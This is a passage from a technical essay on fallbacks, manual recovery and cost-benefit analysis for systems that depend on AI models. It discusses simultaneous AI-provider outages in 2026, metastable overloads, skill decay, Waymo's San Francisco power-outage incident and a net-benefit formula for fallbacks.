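0.02 × 10 ÷ 2 = 0.1

This is twice the figure for a perfect test once a year. Engineers in that position would gain far more by making the test more realistic than by running it more often. In 2001, for example, Amazon could have switched off the cache on one web server every month, and the test would have succeeded every time.

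The fault rate in software is rarely constant, because changes to the primary system, the fallback or something they share introduce many of the faults. Testing after each relevant change is therefore more useful than running the same test on a fixed date.

Engineers can shorten the interval to minutes by sending a small share of real requests through the fallback. Gabrielson says that if a fallback is essential, Amazon exercises it in production as often as possible. This quickly reveals expired passwords and broken code, but it gives some customers worse service. It does not prove that the fallback can carry the whole load. If Amazon had sent 1% of its shipping queries straight to the database, they would probably have succeeded. Engineers therefore also need to test the fallback occasionally at full load, perhaps in one region at a quiet hour, with a quick way to stop the test.

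### Common-cause failure

Suppose a primary system fails once in ten years and its fallback fails in one emergency out of 240. If the two failures are independent, both systems will be down together about once in 2,400 years. Now suppose one primary failure in 20 also disables the fallback. Both will then be down together about once in 185 years. Even perfect testing of the fallback would extend that only to 200 years, because once a fallback is well tested, most joint failures come from causes that disable both systems.

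Engineers have long hoped to avoid common causes of failure by having separate teams write programs for the same task. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this idea in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities independently wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program processed simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Once a program passed 200 acceptance tests, the researchers ran it on a million random inputs and compared its answers with a reference program's.

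Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, when the expected number would have been about 126 if the failures had been independent. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed. Several programmers had made similar mistakes in the difficult parts of the task, and different mistakes sometimes caused failures on the same unusual inputs.

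A second program would still have helped. The published counts imply that an average program failed on about 702 inputs in a million, while both programs in an average pair failed on about 13. Adding the second program would therefore have cut failures by a factor of about 54, if something could detect that the first program's answer was wrong. If the programs had failed independently, the factor would have been nearly 2,000. The students were solving one short numerical problem, so these ratios will not carry over to a payment service or a factory. Two fraud models trained on the same mislabelled payments may well share more errors than the students' programs.

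### The AI outages of 3 September 2026

Many companies that build on AI models plan to switch to another provider if theirs fails. But on the morning of 3 September 2026, three large providers had problems: Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and SpaceXAI (Grok), which many reports still call xAI. Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, noted that outages are common but that it is unusual for all three to go down at once.

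| Provider | Start (Pacific time) | End | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 6:23 a.m. | 9:16 a.m. | Infrastructure issue |
| SpaceXAI | about 6:30 a.m. | about 10:05 a.m. | Outage at its Memphis computing centre |
| OpenAI | about 7:43 a.m. | about 9:55 a.m. | Routing error |

Ticong (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, calculated from the companies' incident records that all three services were affected together for 93 minutes. That figure treats OpenAI's trouble as continuous, but according to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), OpenAI fixed the routing error after 34 minutes and later recorded another period of errors. Not everyone lost access, and Pulsetic, a monitoring service, lists the incident as minor in *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026).

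Nobody has publicly confirmed a common cause, but a link between two of the outages is plausible because Anthropic rents computing capacity from the owner of Grok. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, cites a Bloomberg report that puts the rent for one data centre, in Memphis, at $1.25 billion a month. SpaceXAI apologised to "compute partners" affected by its outage there but did not name them (Engadget, *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'*, 2026). Anthropic had not said whether its own outage was related.

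OpenAI's outage is harder to explain. ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* found that Amazon, Microsoft and Google had reported no cloud downtime, and that Cloudflare, a large network company, said its services were normal. ITPro also mentions a theory among users of the social network X that people who had lost access to Claude and Grok rushed to ChatGPT and overloaded it. The outage's start time fits that theory, but OpenAI did not mention a surge in demand in its statement about a routing error, and no published traffic figures support it.

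The timing alone makes pure coincidence look unlikely. If we assume that each provider is down 0.5% of the time, independently of the others, all three would be down together for about four seconds a year. But outages may cluster on weekday mornings in the United States, when demand rises and engineers start making changes, which would cause overlaps even if the providers shared no equipment.

Whatever the cause, an operator with contracts at all three companies could have lost its main model and both replacements that morning. Switching between models from one provider can protect an operator even less. Claude Mythos 5.1, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 all had errors in the same incident. On 2 June 2026, a single incident at OpenAI slowed responses from its programming interface, caused requests to its coding tool Codex to be wrongly rejected and disrupted ChatGPT logins (OpenAI, 2026).

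A second provider may also be no use even while it is running. In ITPro's *What does disaster recovery look like in an AI-centric world?*, an analyst at the research firm IDC said that, as far as he knew, neither login credentials nor the state of a conversation can simply be moved to another company's model. Ticong suggests a test that would expose this problem. The operator temporarily removes the primary model from a workflow and sees whether employees can finish the same task without requesting new access, rebuilding their prompts or waiting for an engineer. For the test to cover a morning like 3 September, the operator would also have to remove the second provider and try the task with a small model on its own computers, fixed rules or a manual procedure.

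### Overloads that outlast their trigger

Switching to a fallback can cause an overload that continues after the original fault is gone. Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues named this a metastable failure in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021). A trigger pushes the system into a state where it does almost no useful work, and a feedback loop keeps it there after the trigger ends.

Suppose a website makes 20,000 queries a second. Its cache answers 90% of them, so 2,000 a second reach a database that can handle 3,000. Then a brief fault empties the cache. The database now receives all 20,000 queries a second, nearly seven times its capacity. It answers so slowly that the web servers time out before the replies arrive, so they have nothing to put in the cache. The cache is running again, but it stays empty, and the database keeps receiving 20,000 queries a second. If the web servers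 also retry each failed query, it receives even more.

Every component in this example works, so there is nothing to repair. Staff have to break the loop, for example by turning away most visitors so that fewer than 3,000 queries a second reach the database and the cache can refill. Before the fault, the site seemed to have a third of its database capacity to spare. Bronson and colleagues call such a state vulnerable and note that many operators choose to run in it because it is efficient. Avoiding it here would require a database nearly seven times as large, which would be idle most of the time.

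A fallback creates this danger when it uses more of a scarce resource per request than the primary system does, or when many users switch to the same substitute at once. The 2001 outage began this way. Gabrielson's account does not establish whether the overload would have continued after the caches returned, so it may or may not have been metastable.

An overload is much easier to repair if it ends when its trigger is removed. In July 2026, a configuration change at OpenAI sent far more of ChatGPT's web traffic than intended to a small part of the available capacity. Users could not load the site or sign in for about 40 minutes. Engineers reversed the change, and the service recovered as traffic returned to its normal destination.

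Automatic protection can prolong an outage in other ways. On 23 July 2026, faulty network maintenance at one of OpenAI's infrastructure providers cut off traffic to a region, and engineers began to move traffic elsewhere. OpenAI (2026) reports that services had started to recover by 11:16 a.m., but the provider's automatic defence against denial-of-service attacks, which flood a service with traffic, then activated in more regions and dropped traffic there. Full recovery took until about 2:26 p.m., so almost half of the incident came after services first began to recover. OpenAI does not explain what set off the defence, but redirected traffic and reconnecting users can resemble an attack, so the recovery itself may have triggered it falsely. OpenAI has since promised or begun improvements, including more tests of how its services recover from the loss of a region.

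Engineers can reduce these risks by limiting retries, giving the fallback enough capacity for everyone who needs it, and bringing users back gradually. They can also install a cutoff that stops sending requests to a failing service. AWS's *AGENTOPS07-BP01 Implement automated response and recovery mechanisms*, guidance for operators of AI agents, suggests a cutoff that triggers when half of the requests in a minute fail, then tries the service again every 30 seconds. The cutoff protects the failing service, but if it redirects all the requests to a smaller one, it may overload that one instead.

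### Where each piece of advice holds

The same AWS guidance seems to contradict Gabrielson, because it recommends a chain of fallbacks for each of an agent's abilities. If a tool fails, the agent tries an equivalent tool, then offers a reduced service, and finally hands the problem to a person. If a model is unavailable, another takes over. The guidance also warns that relying only on people for recovery scales poorly and can turn routine problems into incidents.

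Much of the disagreement comes from differences in who controls the primary system. Amazon could strengthen or replace its own database, but a company that rents a model from OpenAI or Anthropic can't make the model more reliable. When the model fails, the company has to wait, stop or use something else, so it has a better reason to prepare a fallback than Amazon had for its website.

The AWS guidance also deals mainly with common failures. If hundreds of agents lose access to a tool every week, staff cannot repair each case by hand, and engineers soon learn whether the fallback works. A failure that happens once in ten years doesn't create that much work, so AWS's argument about scale is weak there, and engineers get no regular practice with the fallback. AWS also gives no data on manual recovery. Speed is a better reason to automate recovery from a rare failure, if losses grow too quickly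 for people to respond.

Gabrielson's advice on testing is better than the agent guidance, which calls for failure exercises every quarter in environments separate from the live service. With 0.1 hidden faults a year, quarterly exercises would give a probability of failure on demand of about 0.0125, but only if they could find every fault. Exercises without real traffic would probably have missed the fault that stopped Amazon's website. Still, a team whose agent can send money or delete files has good reason to test the most dangerous failures away from real accounts first.

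Gabrielson's argument against fallbacks is weakest for those that stop safely. His examples all serve the same request by another route, and he approves of programs that stop immediately when they enter a state that nobody planned for. If Amazon's web servers had left out the shipping speed when their caches failed, the page would have worked and the load on the database would have fallen. Serving that slightly reduced page would also have been a fallback. The news site made a similar choice when it served old pages from its cache without needing the broken servers.

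A driverless vehicle needs a prepared way to brake or pull over, because it cannot return an error and let its passengers try again later. It needs this fallback even if the fallback is hard to test, and however reliable the main controller becomes. Its engineers still have to look for hidden faults in the brakes and for a power failure that would disable both the main and backup controllers.

For a fraud team, a short list of rules already stored on each payment server avoids most of Gabrielson's objections, because it needs little computing power and doesn't depend on another company. A second provider's model is riskier. Before relying on it, the team should have a working account and enough guaranteed capacity for a day when other customers are switching too, and should have recently used the model on real payments.

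## What people can do when no fallback exists

When an operator has no fallback, or the fallback doesn't work, staff have to deal with the failure themselves. The operator can judge manual intervention the same way as an automatic mechanism, by how quickly it starts, how many failures it can handle at once, and how often it goes wrong.

### From noticing to containing

Staff have to notice an incident, assign it to the right team, diagnose it and contain its effects. The time to mitigate is the sum of these steps. Suppose a faulty fraud model declines honest customers' payments, which costs the company $1,000 a minute. Staff take 40 minutes to notice, 15 to find the right team, 60 to diagnose the fault and 10 to switch it off:

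(40 + 15 + 60 + 10) × $1,000 = $125,000

An alarm that went off after five minutes would save $35,000. Engineers who could diagnose the fault twice as fast would save $30,000.

Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's GPT models for its cloud customers, has published unusually detailed evidence on each step. In *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) compared incidents in these services from June 2020 to February 2024 with incidents in Microsoft's other cloud services. They took general statistics from hundreds of thousands of incident records. To study causes and repairs, they read by hand a smaller set of only severe incidents with a detailed explanation.

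| | Generative-AI services | Other cloud services |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that people detected, not monitors | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| False alarms among monitors' reports | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| Incidents that an ad hoc fix ended | 22.4% | 54.7% |
| Mean time to mitigate, in normalised units | 1.12 | 0.65 |

People noticed so many of the generative-AI incidents partly because users often reported invalid output. The services were also new, with 45.9% still in development or preview, and engineers had adapted many of the monitors from other kinds of service. The gap may have narrowed since February 2024.

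Late reports also tend to be vague. Staff had to reassign 14.3% of the incidents that people reported, compared with 9.3% of those that monitors reported, partly because monitors name the failing service in the ticket.

Diagnosis is difficult because one symptom can have many causes. If a model returns gibberish, the cause may be a worn-out processor, a wrong setting, a bug or a customer's mistake. Incidents with a written troubleshooting guide ended sooner, but engineers write guides for failures they have seen before, so those incidents may have been easier to resolve anyway.

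Engineers often contain an incident without repairing its cause. Bugs in code caused 21.5% of the severe generative-AI incidents, but engineers ended only 7.6% by changing the code, because they have to write, test and release each change. They ended 15.2% by rollback, and 19.7% ended without any repair.

### Why ad hoc fixes look fast

Microsoft's other services relied on ad hoc fixes more than twice as often, and their incidents ended sooner. Chen and colleagues attribute the shorter incidents partly to the difference in repair methods. They may be right, but the figures do not establish that ad hoc fixes are faster, because engineers choose a repair after seeing the incident.

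Suppose every easy incident takes half an hour to resolve and every hard one takes four hours, whatever the method. If engineers improvise on the easy incidents and use rollback for the hard ones, ad hoc fixes will look eight times as fast as rollback, even though the method makes no difference. A service with more easy incidents will also have more ad hoc fixes and a shorter average resolution time.

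In the study, the generative-AI teams' incidents took longer within every category of repair, including ad hoc fixes, and at every level of severity. The teams would therefore have been slower even with the same mix of repair methods, which suggests that something else was slowing them down.

Time to mitigate is also an incomplete measure of an ad hoc fix. It covers only the time until engineers contain the effects, so it doesn't show whether the fix removed the cause or whether the failure later returned. Among generative-AI incidents, the least severe stayed open longest because nobody hurried to close them, so an average over all incidents partly reflects how long staff were willing to leave small problems alone. A fair test would compare different repairs for the same kind of incident, preferably assigned at random, and count how often the failure returned after each.

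### What improvisation does well

People can handle a failure that nobody foresaw, which is the best argument for improvisation. In one of Microsoft's incidents, a malicious user found a way around the limit on how many images a user could generate with a single request. Engineers blocked the user, switched on a check of the relevant field in each request and enforced a maximum. To build a fallback for that attack, someone would have had to foresee it, and they would probably have closed the gap instead.

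Improvisation also uses no resources on failures that never happen. An operator can imagine a hundred rare failures, of which perhaps two will occur in the next decade. Building fallbacks for all hundred would be a poor use of engineers' time, while the same few capable people can respond to whichever two occur.

But the engineers in this incident were able to block a single user only because the service already had a way to do it. In another incident, engineers temporarily limited the request rate of a customer who was overloading a service. Blocks, rate limits, off switches and readable logs are useful in many different failures, including unforeseen ones. An operator who can't afford many fallbacks can still build these general tools, and without them even excellent engineers may be unable to stop a failure.

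### Skills that fade

The main weakness of relying on people is that they lose the practice they need to take over, as the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, including taking over when the automation fails. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

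She also warned that the first generation of supervisors can hide the problem, because they learned to do the work by hand before the automation arrived and their successors will not have. A company that has just introduced a learned fraud model may have analysts who spent years judging payments themselves, but in ten years it may have none.

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) later measured some of this loss by combining the results of earlier experiments. After more than a year without practice, performance had fallen by about 1.4 standard deviations on average, with larger drops on mental tasks than on physical ones.

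*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) found a similar difference among 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. Their ability to read the instruments and handle the controls was mostly intact, even when they seldom practised. They had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising failed instruments. An engineer who takes over from an adaptive system needs mainly these mental skills, because the physical actions are easy.

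Skills may also decline quickly. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths that can become cancer. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% in the three months after. The study was observational, so changes in the patients or the doctors' workload may explain part of the drop. Even so, operators who plan to switch the AI off and carry on as before may find that their staff perform worse than they did before it was introduced.

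Even a skilled person needs time to understand the situation. Bainbridge noted that operators of industrial plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. In a driving simulator study, *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017), 26 people took from about 2 to 26 seconds to take back control from an automated car when nothing was urgent. At 10 metres per second, the car would have travelled about 260 metres before the slowest person took over. A person may therefore be a good fallback for a data centre's cooling but useless for a vehicle in an emergency.

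### When everyone asks at once

A small team can support a large fleet of machines as long as they need help at different times. Suppose an operator runs 600 driverless vehicles. Each asks for remote help once every two hours, and an answer takes a minute on average. The fleet makes five requests a minute:

600 ÷ 120 = 5

On average, five staff are busy. The operator cautiously employs 12, which by ordinary measures leaves plenty of spare capacity. If requests are independent, Erlang C, a standard formula from telephone engineering, puts the chance that a vehicle has to wait at about 0.6%. Vehicles that do wait will typically get an answer within about ten seconds.

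Then a power cut switches off the traffic lights across half the city. Three hundred vehicles each ask for help at the first dark junction, drive for three minutes after the answer, reach another dark junction and ask again. Twelve people can answer 12 requests a minute, so even if the rest of the fleet asks for nothing, each vehicle gets an answer only once every 25 minutes:

300 ÷ 12 = 25 minutes

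Of those 25 minutes, the vehicle spends three driving, one getting its answer and 21 waiting at a junction. The queue lasts as long as the power cut. To remove it, the operator would need about 75 people answering these vehicles alone, 15 times the number busy on a normal day.

Reducing the number of requests is much easier. If the 300 vehicles could cross 19 of every 20 dark junctions without help, they would keep only about five people busy, and the original team would be large enough.

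The numbers in this example are invented because the companies keep the real ones secret. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, reports that all seven driverless-vehicle companies he asked in February 2026 refused to disclose how often remote staff help their vehicles. The example's ratio of one staff member for every 50 vehicles is realistic, though. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000, or about one for every 43 vehicles.

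### Waymo's vehicles in the San Francisco power outage

On 20 December 2025, an outage cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, including many traffic lights. Waymo had designed its vehicles to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But the vehicles sometimes sent a remote assistant a request to confirm that it was safe to proceed, and waited for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company adopted these checks out of caution early in its service, and that they had worked in smaller outages.

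According to the timeline Waymo (2026) gave California's Public Utilities Commission, some traffic signals were out by noon, but the vehicles had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose far above normal and the answers slowed down. Some vehicles stood at dark junctions and added to the congestion. At about 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended its service and began to park the vehicles or call them back to their depots faster.

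Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo vehicles drove in the affected area at some point, crossing more than 7,000 dark signals. The company also recorded 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, though some had causes other than dark signals, such as ordinary traffic. The vehicles drove on by themselves after more than 96% of the stops. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo's roadside staff or tow trucks retrieved vehicles 62 times.

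SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, notes that Waymo also blamed the same surge for delays on the telephone line that police, firefighters and ambulance crews use to reach the company. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 31 calls from the city to that line, lasting two hours and 36 minutes in total. One staff member was on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold. A stationary Waymo vehicle delayed an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late.

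Most of the complaints to the city came between 6 and 8 p.m., after the company had suspended its service. The suspension stopped new trips, but many vehicles already on the streets still had to cross dark junctions to return to base. Stanford CIS, a research centre on law and technology, pointed out that some were blocking each other. Remote staff who handle each vehicle separately may struggle to clear such a jam, because some vehicles can't move until others have been freed.

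Waymo has told regulators of two cases in which emergency workers moved a vehicle themselves, while the city has records of at least four. In these cases, people outside the company did part of its manual repair. SFMTA says city records were not designed to count such events and probably miss many of them.

Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving vehicles, told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" rather than a failure of the cars' software. The timeline supports him. The vehicles were being cautious when they asked for help, but Waymo had made the mistake of letting hundreds of them depend on one team without a plan for when they all asked at once. It had also received a warning. According to SFMTA, dispatchers called the line five times during an emergency on 8 June 2025 without an effective response, and Waymo dealt with the problem only after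 a text from the mayor.

Since the outage, Waymo has added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights. It can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives vehicles there more context and reduces requests. Its product director told a city hearing in March 2026 that vehicles at dark traffic lights in a regional outage "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (ABC7 News, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, 2026). Waymo also told the hearing that it had improved its staffing for major incidents, but gave no numbers.

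Marking the region is probably the most valuable of these changes, because it cuts demand just when demand would otherwise multiply. But it also removes a human check when conditions are more dangerous than usual. Whether that makes the vehicles less safe depends on how often remote staff corrected bad decisions, which outsiders can't determine. Remote staff also make mistakes. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites a finding by federal investigators that a Waymo vehicle illegally passed a stopped school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant.

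### Practising without the AI

A plan to "switch to manual" is only a guess until staff have tried it. A useful measure is the time to safe manual control, which runs from when the adaptive system shuts off until staff are keeping the process steady and within its limits. An operator can set a target, such as 30 minutes, and test whether staff can meet it.

A chemical plant might use a learned controller to choose the settings for a distillation column and sort the alarms. In a drill, supervisors would pick a quiet period, leave the independent emergency shutdown system on, and switch off both AI functions. An ordinary shift crew would then run the column while someone recorded how long the column took to settle, what mistakes the crew made, and what information they lacked. Newer staff may find that they don't know the normal settings, because the controller has always chosen them. The alarm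 list will also be much longer without the AI to sort it.

Short drills can miss problems that appear only in a long failure. An experienced engineer may run the column well for an hour, but a three-day outage also needs people for the night shifts. Announced drills with hand-picked staff will overstate how well people would cope in a real failure.

The evidence on skill decay suggests that drills should focus on working out what is wrong, since that ability seems to fade faster than the ability to operate the controls. It also suggests that one drill a year is too few for difficult tasks, though each additional drill takes staff away from other work. Staff who have to judge payments or medical images could handle a few normal cases without the AI every week, which would keep them in practice and regularly measure their accuracy.

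Drills also have to reproduce the load. San Francisco wants regulators to require driverless-vehicle companies to write emergency plans and test them with the city, in tabletop exercises (where participants talk through a scenario) and sometimes on the road. A tabletop exercise would reveal that nobody knows whom to call, but not how long 300 vehicles would wait for a team of 12 people. Engineers could measure that wait by sending simulated requests to the real team. KQED reported that a California law would require companies, by 1 July 2026, to connect emergency workers who phone them to a human operator within 30 seconds.

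### Choosing between a person and an automatic repair

Some failures can be repaired either manually or automatically, and the better choice can change from hour to hour. In *Evaluating Trade-Offs of Human Involvement in Self-Adaptive Systems*, Cámara, Garlan and colleagues propose that a system should decide each time whether to involve its operators, considering their training, attention and ability.

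*Reasoning about Human Participation in Self-Adaptive Systems* (Cámara, Moreno and Garlan, 2015) describes a person by opportunity (whether the person is in a position to do the task), willingness and capability. These affect how likely the person is to attempt the repair, how long it will take and whether it will succeed. The paper models the situation as a game of chance in which the system, the people and the environment all make moves, and a program calculates which plan does best. The paper's example is software that manages sensor networks in renewable-energy plants.

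A much simpler calculation shows the main trade-off. Suppose an outage costs $100 a minute. An automatic restart takes two minutes and works 60% of the time. An engineer takes 30 minutes and succeeds 95% of the time. If an unsuccessful repair causes further damage of F dollars, the expected costs are

automatic: $200 + 0.40 × F

engineer: $3,000 + 0.05 × F

The two options break even when F is $8,000. Below that, the operator should use the restart, and above it, call the engineer. If the engineer is exhausted and succeeds only 75% of the time, the break-even point rises to almost $19,000. The operator could then be right to call the engineer for a failure in the afternoon but use the restart for the same failure at four in the morning.

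If a failed restart does no damage, the operator can try it first and call the engineer only if it doesn't work. The choice matters most when an automatic repair could make things worse, for example by deleting evidence the engineer would need.

The method depends on accurate estimates, but failures are too rare to give much data on how often an engineer succeeds. Drills are probably the best source of that data. Operators also can't use the method for a failure nobody has imagined, because there is no automatic repair to compare with the engineer's.

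### AI tools for diagnosis

If AI could diagnose failures quickly and accurately, repairing systems after they fail would be easier, and the case for building fallbacks in advance would be weaker. Tran, Ha and colleagues (2026) tested part of this idea in *CloudIR-Bench*. They collected 950 published incident reports from Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Google Workspace, GitHub and Atlassian. After removing sentences that revealed the answer, they gave eight language models a short description of each incident and asked for its cause and a way to mitigate it.

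The researchers compared the models' answers with what the companies' engineers had written. The scores for causes were modest, and the proposed mitigations tended to be generic. On a 100-point measure of shared sequences of up to four words, no model's top answer averaged more than 0.7 for mitigation on the Azure, Google Cloud or Google Workspace reports. Scores were much higher on a measure of similar meaning, but a plausible wrong answer can also score well on it. Two models also received five similar past incidents as examples, which improved their proposed mitigations more consistently than their proposed causes.

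These results are weak evidence of how much time such a tool would save. An engineer might get a low score for describing the right repair in quite different words. The models also worked from a short text, whereas a tool inside a company could read logs, examine recent changes and run tests. The newest model in the study, GPT-5.2, is no longer among the strongest. But a description of the symptoms often doesn't contain enough information to choose a repair, so even a better model would often need access to the system.

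A fair trial would give engineers the tool for a random selection of incidents and compare the time to mitigate with and without it. If a correct suggestion saved 30 minutes of diagnosis and a wrong one wasted 15, the tool would save time on average as long as more than one suggestion in three was correct. But a wrong suggestion that leads an engineer to delete data or restart a healthy service can do far more harm than wasting 15 minutes, so the operator should still require approval for repairs that are hard to undo.

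Even a perfect diagnosis tool would not remove the other delays. In the fraud example at the start, instant diagnosis would still leave 65 minutes of losses. It would not have helped much in San Francisco either, where Waymo's difficulty was the number of vehicles waiting for an answer.

If an operator rents a diagnosis tool from the same provider as the system it is used to repair, one outage may disable both. Engineers who use the tool for every incident will also have little recent practice working without it, so some of their drills should remove the tool too.

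## Calculating whether a fallback is worth its cost

An operator can judge a fallback by estimating what failures will cost in an average year with and without it. The arithmetic is simple, but the result depends heavily on a few inputs that are hard to estimate.

### The net-benefit formula

Let r be the number of relevant failures a year, and M the loss from each one when staff repair it by hand. Without a fallback, failures cost rM in an average year.

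With a fallback, the loss depends on what happens when the primary system fails. If the trigger misses the failure, staff repair it by hand and the loss is still M. If the trigger detects it and the fallback works, the loss falls to F. If the trigger detects it and the fallback doesn't work, staff have to make the repair anyway, and the broken fallback may cause extra harm, H. Amazon's outage in 2001 had a large H, because the fallback stopped the warehouses as well as the website. With c for coverage and q for the probability of failure on demand, the average loss per failure is

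(1 − c)M + c(1 − q)F + cq(M + H)

The operator also pays for s spurious activations a year, which cost k each, and spends A a year on building, maintaining and testing the fallback. Subtracting all these costs from rM gives

yearly net benefit = r[c(1 − q)(M − F) − cqH] − sk − A

The break-even failure rate is the value of r that makes this zero:

break-even r = (sk + A) ÷ [c(1 − q)(M − F) − cqH]

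If the bracket is negative, the fallback does more harm than good in an average failure, and no failure rate can justify it.

### An invented example

Suppose a payment company is considering a fallback for its fraud model. All the figures are invented.

| Term | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| r | Failures a year | 0.2, or one in five years |
| c | Coverage | 0.8 |
| q | Probability of failure on demand | 0.1 |
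| M | Loss under manual repair | $5m |
| F | Loss when the fallback works | $0.5m |
| H | Extra harm when the fallback fails | $2m |
| s | Spurious activations a year | 4 |
| k | Cost of each spurious activation | $20,000 |
| A | Yearly cost of building, maintaining and testing | $400,000 |

In an average failure, the fallback saves

0.8 × 0.9 × $4.5m − 0.8 × 0.1 × $2m = $3.08m

The yearly net benefit is

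0.2 × $3.08m − 4 × $20,000 − $400,000 = $136,000

The break-even failure rate is $480,000 ÷ $3.08m, or about 0.156 failures a year (one every 6.4 years). If failures came once in seven years instead of once in five, the company would lose about $40,000 a year on the fallback. A few years of records aren't enough to distinguish between those two rates.

### Finding values for the terms

To estimate F, the company can run the fallback on past payments. It should add up the amounts of the frauds that the fallback would have approved but the main model would have stopped, then add the cost of the honest payments that the fallback would have declined. The company can't get F from a drop in an accuracy score.

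The yearly cost A has to include a share of the construction cost. *The Benefits and Costs of Cybersecurity Risk Reduction* (Krutilla, Alexeev and colleagues, 2021) calculates the yearly cost of a protective system as its depreciation plus the return that the organisation requires on its money. Suppose the fallback costs $1m to build, loses 20% of its value a year as the primary system changes, and has to earn 10%. That comes to $300,000 a year, and maintenance and testing might add $100,000, bringing A to $400,000. If the primary system changed so fast that the fallback lost a third of its value each year, A would be about $533,000 and almost all the net benefit would disappear. Charging the whole $1m to the first year would make almost any durable fallback look too expensive.

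Industrial plants have long had to estimate the cost of spurious activations, which their engineers call spurious trips. Cenosco's *SIS Spurious Trip Calculator* describes how to decide whether a design that avoids some of these trips is worth buying. Engineers compare the reduction in economic risk with the investment and the added costs of testing and repair, and consider the investment justified if the return is above 15%. The calculation usually leaves out safety because a trip puts the plant into a safe state. exida (2010), a consultancy, warns that an overdesigned safety system can trip more often and that the trips themselves sometimes reduce safety. For the payment company, k should include the honest customers who couldn't pay while the fallback was active.

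A more sensitive trigger usually raises both c and s. In the example, raising coverage from 80% to 90% is worth $77,000 a year, so the change pays only if it adds fewer than four spurious activations a year.

### Drills and fallbacks as partial substitutes

Now suppose the company could spend $100,000 a year on drills for manual repair, which would cut M from $5m to $4m. It can choose the drills, the fallback, both or neither.

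| Choice | Total cost in an average year |
|---|---|
| Neither | $1.000m |
| Drills only | $0.900m |
| Fallback only | $0.864m |
| Both | $0.908m |

Each measure is worthwhile alone. The drills save $100,000 a year after their own cost, and the fallback saves $136,000. If two managers proposed them separately, each comparing their own measure with doing nothing, the company would approve both and spend $44,000 a year more than with the fallback alone.

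The fallback and the drills are partial substitutes because they reduce some of the same losses. Once the company has a fallback, the trigger misses 20% of failures and the fallback doesn't work in another 8%, so staff have to repair only 28% by hand. The drills then save $56,000 a year but still cost $100,000. If staff are already well drilled, a working fallback saves $3.5m per failure instead of $4.5m, which turns its net benefit into a net loss of $8,000 a year.

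The best choice depends on how often the system fails. With the other figures unchanged, neither measure is worth paying for if failures come less than once in ten years. The drills alone are cheapest between once in ten years and about once in 5.5 years, and the fallback alone is cheapest between about once in 5.5 years and about once in 2.8 years. The company should pay for both only if failures are more frequent than that. The break-even rate of one failure in 6.4 years is therefore too low a threshold for choosing the fallback, because it compares the fallback with doing nothing when drills are also available.

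Making the primary system more reliable is another alternative to the fallback. If engineers could halve the failure rate to 0.1 failures a year, the fallback would cost $172,000 a year more than it saved. Halving the failure rate would be a better choice than the fallback if it cost less than $364,000 a year.

Timms (2006), in *Determination of Safety Integrity Levels Taking into Account ALARP*, gives an extreme example from the process industries. A toxic release would kill ten workers, a dangerous situation arises once in ten years, the plant runs for 30 years, and the calculation allows £2m for each death prevented. On a plant with no protection, a nearly perfect safety system would be worth about £60m. But Timms assumes that earlier measures have already cut the chance of failure to three in a million, and finds that reducing it to one in ten million is worth only £174 over the plant's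 life. He appears to count the rarity of the dangerous situation twice, because he takes the three in a million from a risk scale that already accounts for that rarity. Correcting this raises the figure to £1,740, which would still pay for very little engineering.

The overlap is smaller if one measure improves the other. If each drill also tests the fallback, and this halves q from 0.1 to 0.05, the cost of having both falls to $0.864m, the same as the fallback alone. The company could then reasonably choose both, particularly if it expected failures that its trigger was not designed to detect.

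### Which inputs change the decision

The next table changes one input at a time. It gives the value at which the fallback becomes no better than doing nothing, and the value at which it becomes no better than drills alone.

| Input | Value in the example | Equal to doing nothing | Equal to drills alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures a year | 0.2 | 0.156 | 0.183 |
| Coverage | 80% | 62% | 75% |
| Probability of failure on demand | 10% | 23% | 13% |
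| Extra harm when the fallback fails | $2m | $10.5m | $4.25m |
| Spurious activations a year | 4 | 10.8 | 5.8 |
| Yearly cost of the fallback | $400,000 | $536,000 | $436,000 |

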